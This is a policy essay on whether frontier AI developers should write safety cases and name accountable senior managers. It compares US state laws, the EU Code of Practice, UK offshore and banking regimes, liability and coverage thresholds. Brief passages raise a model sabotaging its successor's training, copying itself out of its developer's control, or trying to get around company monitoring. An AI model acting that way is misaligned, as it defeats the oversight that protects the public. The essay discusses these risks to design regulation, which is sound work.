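# Requiring Safety Cases and Named Responsible Managers at Frontier AI Developers

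## What safety cases and named-manager rules are, and what the law requires today

A safety case is a written argument that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The company responsible for the system writes it, usually for a regulator who can reject it. Operators of offshore oil platforms, nuclear plants and railways have written safety cases for decades. A named-manager rule requires a company to tell its regulator which senior person is responsible for each part of the business. It also lets the regulator act against that person if something goes wrong there and the person did too little to prevent it. The best-known example is the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) in banking.

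Both duties have been proposed for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The proposals address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or very large damage from one event. As of October 2026, three American states and the European Union have enacted laws on that risk. None of the three state laws requires a developer to argue that a particular model is safe enough. An EU code contains something close to that requirement, but companies may decline to follow the code. None of these laws holds an individual manager accountable for a catastrophe.

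### An example of each duty

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a new model trained on a good deal of biology. Its safety case would open with a claim specific enough to disprove: offering the model through the company's own servers, with its filters on, does not materially raise the chance that someone builds a biological weapon. The company might argue that untrained people get little more from the model than from textbooks and a search engine, and that the filters catch most of the requests that could help someone build a weapon. As evidence, it might offer a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without the model, and the results of specialists who tried to get past the filters. A careful author would also list the defeaters, which are reasons the case might fail. For example, the specialists may have given up after two days, while a real attacker would have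 months. If the company later decides to let customers download the model and run it themselves, the argument about filters no longer holds and the company needs a new case.

The duty to write a safety case is meant to make the company itself work out whether its test results justify the release, and show its reasoning. A list of results, however long, is not a safety case, because it leaves that work to the reader.

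Now suppose the same company has given its regulator a statement of responsibilities, a document that lists what each senior manager is responsible for. The statement requires the head of testing to make sure the biological tests are complete before any release. The company releases the model with half of them undone. A regulator with power only over the company would fine it, and the shareholders would bear the cost. With the statement, the regulator can also ask the head of testing what she did. If she warned the chief executive in writing and he overruled her, she has probably taken reasonable steps, which is the usual test, and the regulator would then question him. If she signed the release form without opening the results, she may face a fine or a ban from holding such a post.

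A legislature can impose either duty without the other, but each is weaker alone. If no manager is named, a consultant can write a safety case that no executive has read. A named manager's responsibility for "safety" is vague if the company has no safety case, because the regulator must work out what the company believed about the model before it can say what the manager should have done.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore regulations

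Britain extended safety case requirements to offshore platforms after the worst accident in the history of its oil industry, which destroyed Occidental Petroleum's Piper Alpha oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers removed a pressure safety valve from one of the platform's two condensate pumps and closed the opening with a metal plate. When the other pump failed that evening, the night shift started the first one, not knowing that its valve was missing. Condensate escaped past the plate and exploded. The platform's fire walls could not withstand the blast, and the fire then burst the gas pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to neighbouring platforms. The disaster killed 167 people, many of whom had gathered in the accommodation block to wait for helicopters that could not land.

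The government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry. His report, *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (1990), made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. Cullen found that the permit system, which should have told the night shift about the missing valve, had broken down in practice. An inspector from the Department of Energy had visited the platform in June 1988 and found little wrong, but Cullen thought the inspection superficial. More inspectors alone would not have solved the problem, because separate regulations set specifications for construction, life-saving appliances and fire-fighting equipment, and an inspector could work through them without asking whether the people aboard would survive a large gas fire. Neither the company nor the department had to answer that question for the platform to operate.

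Cullen's remedy was to make the operator answer it. Under the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992, every operator had to send a safety case for each installation to the Health and Safety Executive, which had taken over offshore safety from the Department of Energy. The operator could not lawfully run the installation until the Executive had accepted the case. The operator had to show in the case that its management system was adequate and that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks, and reduced them to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). ALARP requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth. By November 1995 the Executive had accepted a case for every existing installation. Ministers replaced the regulations in 2005 and 2015 but kept the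 principle.

Nuclear operators were already writing safety cases before Cullen's inquiry, and regulations from 1984 required onshore chemical plants to produce a comparable report. The inquiry gave safety cases a public justification that people still cite when proposing them for new industries.

The disaster also suggests that the second duty has limits. British law had required a manager in charge of every offshore installation since 1971. Piper Alpha's manager died in the fire, and Cullen found that he had not taken effective command of an evacuation. Having a manager in charge also did not address the hazards that the company had failed to analyse.

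### Prescriptive and goal-setting rules

Lawyers call the older offshore rules prescriptive because they tell the company what to do, such as building the wall between two modules to resist fire for a given number of minutes. A goal-setting rule states the required result, such as that the people on board can reach a refuge and stay alive there until rescue comes, and lets the company choose how to achieve it. Inspectors enforce a prescriptive rule by looking for breaches, but a goal-setting rule requires the company to show that it meets the goal, even if an inspector finds nothing wrong.

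Under prescriptive rules, a company knows what it must do, a junior inspector can check compliance, and a court can recognise a violation. Such rules suit industries where many firms use similar equipment and the ways it can fail are well known. They work badly when technology changes faster than officials can redraft the rules, or when an accident results from a combination of parts that would each pass inspection alone.

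Goal-setting rules suit industries with a small number of large firms that have unusual equipment and more technical knowledge than any government department. Frontier developers fit that description well, which is the best reason to think the offshore model might work for AI. But goal-setting rules also require a regulator who can judge a safety argument as competently as the company can write one, and some shared idea of how safe is safe enough. Offshore engineers could draw on decades of data about how often valves leak and pumps fail, while AI developers have no comparable record of how often a model helps an attacker or escapes its controls. A safety case for a model will therefore rely more on judgement, and a regulator will find it harder to reject.

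The American laws on frontier AI belong to neither category. They require each developer to write, publish and follow its own rules on subjects chosen by the legislature, an approach scholars call management-based regulation. The resulting document, a safety framework, describes how the developer will assess and reduce severe risks in general. Even an excellent framework may contain no argument about the model the developer is about to release.

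### The enacted laws compared

The relevant rules come from three US states and the European Union. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law on 29 September 2025 and is in force. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, takes effect in stages, and its central duties start on 1 January 2028. The EU AI Act already binds companies that offer general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply with it.

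| Law | Published safety framework | Argument that a particular model's risk is acceptable | Named responsible individual | Personal sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | No. Developers publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | No | None. Penalties fall on the developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | No. Same summaries as in California | No. Developers name three contacts for official inquiries | None aimed at managers. A small filing penalty applies to "any person" |
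| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | No. Same summaries, plus a yearly audit of compliance | No direct duty. The auditor assesses how the developer designates and empowers senior personnel | None aimed at managers. Same filing penalty as in New York |
| EU, AI Act with Code of Practice | Partly. The full framework goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary where one is needed to assess or reduce risk | Yes, for companies that follow the Code, in a Model Report to the AI Office | No. Companies allocate responsibility to bodies and roles | None. Fines fall on the provider |

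### California

The main duties in SB 53 apply to developers above set levels of training compute and revenue. Such a developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. When it deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps it took under the framework.

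SB 53 neither uses the term "safety case" nor requires developers to produce one, although some secondary accounts describe it as doing so. A developer must summarise what it assessed and what it found, but it need not state what level of risk would be acceptable, conclude that the model falls below that level, or explain how the results support releasing the model. The nearest provision is the fourth of the ten subjects, which covers how the developer reviews its assessments and the adequacy of its mitigations when deciding whether to deploy. It requires the developer to describe a procedure, and the same description can serve for every model the company makes.

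SB 53 can indirectly require a safety case, because a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework is liable to a civil penalty. If a company commits in its framework to preparing a safety case before each major release, that commitment becomes enforceable. However, the company can remove the commitment at any time if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. New York and Illinois have the same arrangement.

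The omission looks deliberate. The California Legislature declared in its findings that it intended "to create more transparency" and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. The law it passed requires transparency but leaves due care up to developers.

SB 53 requires even less of individuals. The ninth subject of the framework is "internal governance practices", which a company can describe without naming anyone. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and the developer pays them. A large developer must also run an anonymous channel for safety staff to report dangers. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. An executive who has received those reports will struggle to claim ignorance later, but SB 53 imposes no consequences on executives for having known about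 the dangers.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The replacement repealed the entire first version and follows California's law closely, often word for word. Among other differences, a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each of the ten subjects. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and allows it to consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office could conceivably use that power to ask for something like a safety case, but the act's own examples are much more modest, such as sending frameworks to the office,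 and a developer would have good grounds to challenge a rule that went so far beyond them.

New York does require every large developer to name people, in a disclosure statement that lists a first, second and third point of contact. The first is responsible for receiving inquiries from government. A junior lawyer could do this job, and it carries no liability. The act also preserves a developer's right to argue that some other person, entity or factor was responsible for a harm.

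Illinois went further by requiring a yearly independent audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed its act on 6 July 2026, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, count it as the third state law of this kind and the first to require such an audit. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the audit covers compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance at a company whose framework set its danger thresholds far too high.

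The auditor must also give a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, "including its designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation. This is the only mention of responsible senior managers in any of the three state laws, and the Illinois act doesn't require a developer to designate any. A developer that has designated nobody, or has chosen someone without authority, can expect the auditor to report this, and a redacted copy of the report goes on the developer's website and to the state. That may embarrass a company into making a proper appointment. The audit provisions require a signature only from the lead auditor, who certifies the results, and don't require any executive of the developer to certify anything.

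In Illinois and New York, the state may impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a current disclosure statement or submits false information in one. The penalty is most naturally read as applying to the developer, which has the duty to file, but it could also reach individuals because both acts include them in the definition of "person". Even then, it would punish a paperwork failure, not how anyone managed a catastrophic risk.

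### What became of the senior-personnel clause

The phrase in the Illinois audit provision appeared earlier in California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required a developer to implement its safety protocol as written, including by designating senior personnel responsible for ensuring that employees and contractors complied. It would also have required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly statement of compliance and describe how they had verified it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later the legislature passed SB 53, without the designation clause. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, called SB 53 a "strategic shift" from the broader SB 1047.

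New York's first RAISE text included a version of the named-manager rule, requiring each developer's written safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The legislature removed that clause when it repealed the text in favour of California's wording, and nothing in the new article replaced it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also lists third-party audits and whistleblower protections among the terms of earlier drafts that the final act omits.

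Two state legislatures have passed a duty to designate a responsible manager, but it is not law in either state. This does not show that either state considered the duty and rejected it. In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's focus on the largest models regardless of their use, and did not discuss the clause. In New York, the clause was most likely lost when the state adopted another state's text as its template. The clause also fell short of a full named-manager rule, because neither bill set a penalty for the designated person or required the company to give the regulator a statement of that person's responsibilities.

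### The European Union

The AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to assess and mitigate that risk, but it does not specify in detail how. The Code of Practice provides that detail, and its Safety and Security chapter is more demanding than any of the American statutes.

A company that signs the Code first writes a framework describing its processes. The framework must state and justify in advance the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including the tiers of risk the company will use, and outline the mitigations needed at each tier. Before putting a model on the market, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and determines whether they are acceptable under its criteria. If they are not, it adds mitigations and starts again from the first step. The European Commission's text,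 unlike California's, therefore requires a company to decide how much risk is too much before it knows how the model will score.

The company puts its reasoning in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under the Code's seventh commitment, the report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins the company has allowed. It must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how the company decided to proceed. In safety-case terms, this is a claim with an argument and a list of potential defeaters, and a company that took it seriously would have written most of a safety case. However, the Code does not require the company to link each claim to its argument and evidence in a structure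 that an outsider can follow. Nor does the AI Office have to accept the report before release, whereas an offshore operator in 1993 could not run a new platform until the regulator had accepted its safety case.

The Code's eighth commitment requires the company to define who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the controls function. The company must spread these tasks across its board, executives and operational teams, and give the people responsible adequate resources. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a template based on the Code that gives risk responsibility its own section. Because the framework must describe how responsibility is allocated, the AI Office in effect receives an organisation chart for risk. It could show, for example, that a risk committee has oversight and the head of research owns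 the risk. The Code does not make either of them personally answerable to the regulator, and fines under the AI Act fall on the company.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code a voluntary tool. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may show compliance by other appropriate means. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that does not sign must still assess and mitigate systemic risk, but it has made no commitment to write a Model Report. The Code itself warns that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained its enforcement powers, which include demanding information and access to models. After two months, it is too early to know whether the AI Office will treat a thin justification as a breach.

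### The United Kingdom

Britain created the offshore safety case and the senior managers regime but has applied neither to frontier AI. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. No bill followed, and the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists none. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks...*. The committee can only recommend legislation, and its proposal is much broader than a law on catastrophic risk.

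## Stating the aim: preventing catastrophe compared with protecting financial stability

Many proposals for regulating frontier AI borrow from finance. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA regulates American brokerage firms, which fund it, and a federal agency supervises it. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think a body like this could work, and say that choosing the form of the institution "was never the hard part". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also draws on finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly, to argue for regulating AI developers as companies instead of regulating each model.

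Financial regulators, however, expect some of the firms they oversee to fail, and they have made arrangements to keep the harm to the public tolerable. Anyone who uses their methods in an AI law has to decide whether the same attitude to failure makes sense for AI developers.

### What a bank regulator is for

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is part of the Bank of England and supervises around 1,292 banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and large investment firms. Parliament gave it the general objective of promoting those firms' "safety and soundness", mainly by keeping their business from destabilising the financial system and by limiting the damage when one fails. The PRA tells banks in its guide to supervision that "we do not seek to operate a zero-failure regime" (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2023). Andrew Bailey, its first head, said the same before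 it opened in 2013, according to Professional Adviser's *Banking regulator still expecting failures in new regime*.

Four arrangements make that position reasonable. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is largely shareholders' money and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. If a bank cannot repay its depositors, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme does so, up to a limit. The Bank of England can lend to a bank that is solvent but short of cash. And when a bank cannot be saved, the Bank of England can take control of it, make shareholders and creditors bear the losses, and keep accounts and payments running, a process called "resolution".

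In March 2023, for example, the Bank of England sold the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC for £1 over a weekend, and customers could use their accounts on the Monday. Parliament later passed the Bank Resolution (Recapitalisation) Act 2025 so that the Bank of England can use the banking industry's money to prop up a failing bank while the Bank of England finds a buyer. The UK government's *Banking Act 2009 special resolution regime code of practice* now reflects this change.

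The PRA also sees a benefit in letting banks fail. If investors expect the government to rescue a bank, they will lend to it cheaply however badly its managers behave, and the managers will take bigger risks, a problem economists call moral hazard.

In an October 2023 speech summarised by the National Law Review, the PRA's chief executive, Sam Woods, rejected a zero-failure regime but said the PRA had "zero appetite for systemic financial crises". An AI catastrophe is therefore more comparable to a systemic crisis, such as that of 2008, than to the failure of one bank, which is closer to a developer going bankrupt. An AI regulator could accept a developer's bankruptcy without much concern, provided someone kept its models secure. A developer could also cause a catastrophe in its most profitable year, when the warning signs that bank regulators usually look for would be absent.

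### How the aims differ

Most of what people lose in a bank failure is money, which someone else can replace. But the harm from the 2008 crisis went beyond losses that were repaid. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* notes that the crisis affected migration and inequality around the world, and no compensation scheme covered people who lost their jobs. Economies did recover, however. The catastrophes covered by the state AI laws include mass death, which payments to relatives cannot adequately compensate, and some researchers fear events from which no society would recover.

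The two kinds of failure also harm different people. A bank's shareholders and bondholders chose to take a risk in exchange for a return, so the authorities can fairly make them bear losses first. Someone who dies of an engineered disease may never have heard of the company whose model helped to make it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains why this weakens the developer's incentives. Customers will leave a company whose model keeps inventing facts, so competition gives the company a reason to fix the problem. They have much less reason to leave over a small chance of disaster to other people.

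Banks can use records of millions of loans to estimate how many borrowers will default in a recession. Those estimates failed badly before 2008, but regulators could then study what had gone wrong and compare it with earlier crises. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale the state laws describe. Smaller incidents are useful evidence, but a regulator needs a theory of how they could grow before it can infer much about the largest ones. INSEAD Knowledge warns that copying finance's tools for measuring risk could lead regulators to overlook dangers that have no precedent. A risk nobody has measured may be very small, but a developer cannot show that it is by pointing to a clean record only a few years long.

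Financial harm spreads largely through contracts and loss of confidence. Banks owe depositors money on demand but lend it out for years, so a rumour can start a run that brings down a sound bank. Officials can stop a run by guaranteeing deposits or lending cash. International rules also require the largest banks to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, which gives governments time to coordinate. But a serious AI crisis would need a response within a day, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Central bank lending cannot stop an infection, and anyone who steals a model can run as many copies as their machines allow.

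Finally, an AI model can be dangerous before release, because developers use their newest models for their own research, whereas a new kind of mortgage harms nobody until a bank sells it. In an essay on supervising AI developers, Michael Bennett expects the most serious future risks to arise inside the companies. A model might sabotage the training of its successor or copy itself out of the company's control, or a thief might steal it. If a law's stated aim is the safety of products on the market, the regulator will struggle to justify asking about these risks before release.

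### The same failure rate in banking and AI

Suppose that five developers each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing an event from which society cannot recover. If the chances are independent and stay the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such event is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^(5 × 10) ≈ 4.9%

Assuming independence has a limited effect on the figure. If a shared flaw meant that all five developers would fail in the same year or not at all, the figure would fall to about 1%. No other pattern of failures could raise it above 5%, the sum of the fifty yearly chances.

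If each of the PRA's 1,292 firms had the same 0.1% annual chance of failure, the PRA should expect about thirteen failures in a decade. Few people would call that a scandal. The international formula that many large banks use to set capital against bad loans is designed around this rate, since it allows losses to exceed a bank's capital about once in a thousand years. Each failure has a limited cost, which the surviving banks can help to pay, and the regulator can correct its rules before the next one. Over many years, the gains from lending outweigh the losses from failures. An unrecoverable event can't be offset in this way, because nobody could collect the later gains or use the lesson.

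The example also shows why a regulator cannot judge each developer's risk in isolation. To keep the ten-year chance below 1%, each of the five developers would have to stay below about 0.02% a year, or one in 5,000. With ten developers, the limit would be one in 10,000. A company writing its own safety case cannot know how much of the national risk allowance it may use, so somebody has to set that amount. A legislature has the best claim to do so, because the people exposed to the risk never agreed to bear it.

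Nobody can measure these probabilities well enough to enforce a limit on them, and aiming for zero risk would amount to banning development. Some people would also accept a risk of a few per cent for the sake of new medicines, or because they expect less careful developers abroad to take the lead otherwise. But the arithmetic still shows that "rare" is far too weak a standard for unrecoverable events, and that the law should separate them from harms that a company can repair and pay for.

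The PRA's statute makes safety and soundness the primary objective, and competition and economic growth secondary ones. The PRA interprets its competition duty as requiring it to consider options that would help competition more, but not to adopt them. An AI law could likewise make preventing catastrophe the primary objective, during development as well as after release, and make growth secondary. If the two ranked equally, regulators would tend to put growth first, because they could easily see the economic harm from delaying a model but not whether the delay had prevented a catastrophe.

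### Banks or reactors as the model

Bennett argues for "dedicated continuous supervision", in which officials with wide access to information follow one company throughout the year. He finds it fully developed only in nuclear power and finance. He thinks finance is the more instructive example, even though a reactor accident looks more like an AI catastrophe than a bank run does.

Bennett's reasons concern how the companies behave. The danger at nuclear plants is somewhat concentrated at new sites and in new designs, although routine operation has also caused accidents. A large bank changes constantly and can go from healthy to insolvent between two inspections. Big banks are also harder for outsiders to understand than nuclear plants, and they have a history of obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. AI developers change even faster than banks, and even the people who make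 their models understand them poorly. He is less sure that developers will evade rules as banks have, but they have a lot of money at stake. Supervisors of AI developers could also do most of their work remotely, as British bank supervisors do, whereas American nuclear inspectors keep offices at the plants.

The cost of supervision looks manageable. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight most important American banking groups. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the frontier of AI.

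His case is persuasive about how to watch a company, but a legislature can't use it to decide how much failure to accept. Nuclear power is the better guide for that decision. A nuclear regulator also has to protect people who never did business with the operator, and it decides whether a reactor is safe enough before the reactor runs. American regulators use a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. That is a tenth of the rate in the example above, even though the containment building may still protect the public from such an accident.

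Bennett also concedes that AI lacks the accepted measures of risk that banks and reactors have. He sees this as a further reason to give supervisors discretion, since nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. But this lack also makes discretion more dangerous, because a supervisor may drift towards the company's own view of its risks, and outsiders will find it hard to prove that this has happened. Finance's record is another reason for caution, because before 2008 supervisors who examined banks one at a time missed the ways in which trouble could pass between them.

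### Which financial tools carry over

Supervision carries over from financial regulation to AI with the least change. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* traces it to bank oversight, where officials can read internal documents, interview staff and require changes. An AI supervisor would need similar powers but different expertise, and would have to start work well before a model's release.

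Regulators could also use stress tests for AI. A bank regulator describes a severe recession and asks whether each bank has enough capital to survive it. An AI regulator could describe a skilled attacker with six months and a large budget, or a model that tries to get around the company's monitoring, and ask which controls would still work. The regulator should choose the scenario, as it does in banking, so that a company cannot pick an attack it has already prepared for. The test would produce evidence for a safety case, and someone would have to judge whether that evidence was good enough, because there would be no single ratio to compare with a minimum as there is in banking. Even in banking, crises are too rare for anyone to show conclusively that stress tests prevent them.

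**Resolution plans** must be altered more. A bank's plan keeps payments running while the owners lose their money. A developer needs a plan for its own insolvency because its most valuable assets are likely to be software and staff. The staff can leave within days, and a liquidator must sell the software for the best price. Ben Gil Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, warns that less scrupulous companies or foreign rivals could acquire what remains. The plan should say who would guard the models and who must approve a buyer.

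A developer also needs a plan for stopping a dangerous model even when the company is solvent. The plan should cover how fast the company can cut off access and what happens to hospitals or utilities that depend on the model. The company cannot recall a model that the public has already downloaded, so the decision to permit downloads deserves more scrutiny than a decision it can reverse.

Banking's practice of naming responsible managers can work for AI developers if the law ties those managers' responsibilities to work they must do before any harm occurs, such as finishing tests or keeping a model secure. A regulator can fine a bank executive after a failure and expect later executives to be more careful. An unrecoverable AI catastrophe would leave no chance to apply that lesson, so an AI regulator would have to be willing to act when a manager skips a test, even if nobody was harmed.

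### Capital requirements for AI developers

Capital requirements are bank regulators' best-known tool, but they suit AI developers poorly. A bank's capital absorbs the bank's own losses when borrowers default. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, however, the people who lose power bear the loss, and the developer's capital absorbs none of it unless a court orders the company to pay.

Peter Chatwell, a former investment bank trader who now researches explainable AI, nevertheless proposes that developers hold reserves in proportion to the risk that their models are misaligned, meaning that the models pursue goals their makers did not intend. His illustrative scale sets the reserve as a share of the revenue from selling a model's output: 1–3% for narrow systems whose outputs can mostly be proved correct, 5–10% for general models that have passed outside testing, and 20–35% or more for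 highly capable models whose reasoning nobody can verify. He expects investors to value a company less if it has to hold larger reserves, which would give its managers a reason to make models that outsiders can check.

One reader objected that banks hold capital because they pose financial risks, whereas people worried about misalignment mainly fear extinction and lost livelihoods. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial risks matter more, but thought financial cost was probably the only way policymakers could put pressure on developers. That overlooks their power to forbid a release. Still, the proposal is easier to defend as a way to put pressure on developers than as a way to fund compensation. At the 35% rate, a developer that earned $40 billion from its most opaque model would reserve $14 billion, less than a thousandth of the $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States, according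 to an estimate Friedman cites.

As an incentive, the scale has two weaknesses. A reserve based on revenue is zero for a model used only internally, which is where Bennett expects the worst risks. The scale also needs reliable grades of risk. Banks have decades of data on defaults, yet according to the National Law Review, Woods complained in 2023 that differences in how they weight their risks were reducing confidence in the banking system.

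Trout doubts that reserves would change much. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times. He thinks the race for market share matters more, because the people running it believe that the winner may decide humanity's future. This is an intuition about two unusual men. A reserve that grew with each riskier model might have more effect than a fixed sum, but nobody has offered better evidence that it would.

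Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, prefers compulsory insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a single specialised insurer owned by the developers. This insurer could refuse cover to a company with poor safeguards, and it would not be racing to release models itself. But he estimates that commercial insurance could cover one company for at most about $20 billion, and he calls existential risks uninsurable.

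### Making developers pay afterwards

Liability is limited in the same way, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million. If it could remove the risk for $300 million a year, society would gain from the precaution but shareholders would lose. Lawyers call a company in this position "judgment-proof".

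The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states, would impose strict liability on frontier developers. Victims would have to show that an AI model caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. The bill covers, among other things, events with at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Victims could recover the full amount from any developer that contributed to the model, including the maker of an earlier version, and the developer that paid could then seek a share from the others.

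Strict liability would spare victims from having to prove what a careful developer would have done, which is the hardest part of their case when the industry has no settled standards. A company could not avoid paying by showing that it had written an excellent safety case. But the bill does not require developers to hold insurance or capital, so a developer could still lose no more than its assets. The bill may also make some individuals liable, since its definition of a developer includes any "person" who controls one through day-to-day authority over training or release. An executive's personal wealth would cover little of a trillion-dollar claim, but the threat of liability might make executives more attentive.

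Friedman would increase the money available for claims by making other frontier developers pay what the developer responsible for the harm cannot. The idea comes from the American state associations that cover the claims of insolvent insurers. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, calculated by a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. To discourage recklessness, the other developers would normally pay only after the responsible one had run out of money.

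If the example included four more developers worth $100 billion each, victims could recover up to $500 billion, half of their loss. The careless developer could still lose only its own $100 billion, so its calculation wouldn't change. But its four rivals would together face an expected loss of $400 million a year from its conduct, so they would have good reason to press it to spend the $300 million, or even to help pay.

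The scheme therefore depends on rivals knowing enough about each other's work to object in time. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, if necessary with an exemption from competition law. His suggested formula would not help much, because all three inputs measure a company's size and activity, so a developer that doubled its spending on safeguards would owe the same share as before. The other developers might also lose their wealth when victims needed it. An AI catastrophe could lead governments to restrict the whole industry, and investors would sell shares in every company in it.

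How much this matters depends on the size of the disaster. Trout concluded in 2025 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay a $20 billion judgment, while many start-ups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion. By September 2026 it was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*. A company of that size might survive a claim as large as the $125 billion of damage from Hurricane Katrina, another of Friedman's comparisons, if investors remained confident in it. It could not pay for the damage from a pandemic. The fear of being sued also gives it no more reason to prevent a $16 trillion disaster than one just large enough to bankrupt it.

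## Deciding which developers are covered and how much is asked of them

A law meant to prevent catastrophe has to cover every company that could cause one, and it should leave out the many that could not. Lawyers call this balance proportionality. To strike it, the legislature must decide which developers the law covers, and then how much work each of them has to do. Legislators who worry about the cost to small firms often exempt them, when they could instead cover them and require less of them.

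### Compute, revenue, spending and capability

The state laws start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform to train a model. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 operations. DLA Piper (2025) notes that President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, used the same figure, and that the EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. A company can estimate its compute before training begins, so it knows early whether the law will apply. But nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10^26. Supporters of California's vetoed SB 1047 mostly defended the figure as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025).

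California adds a second line at $500 million of gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates. Under the statute's text, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer over the compute line but under the revenue line has fairly light duties. It must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer over both lines must also write a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments.

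A revenue threshold could miss a company that has no customers yet or that keeps its best model for its own use. A threshold based on research spending would cover both. Anthropic (2026), itself a frontier developer, proposes covering any company that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In an earlier post, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, Anthropic suggested a revenue cut-off of about $100 million.

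The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, uses both revenue and spending to decide which developers are covered. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, a month after a discussion draft that, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, used California's two figures. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a "large" tier for developers with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, and a "very large" tier with thresholds of $5 billion and $10 billion. Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, reports that the bill keeps the 10^26 line and that its dollar thresholds apply to the previous 36 months. If that means the total for the period, a company spending $350 million a year would meet the spending threshold for "large". The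 text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts security and evaluation as development spending, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by relabelling research as safety work. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November.

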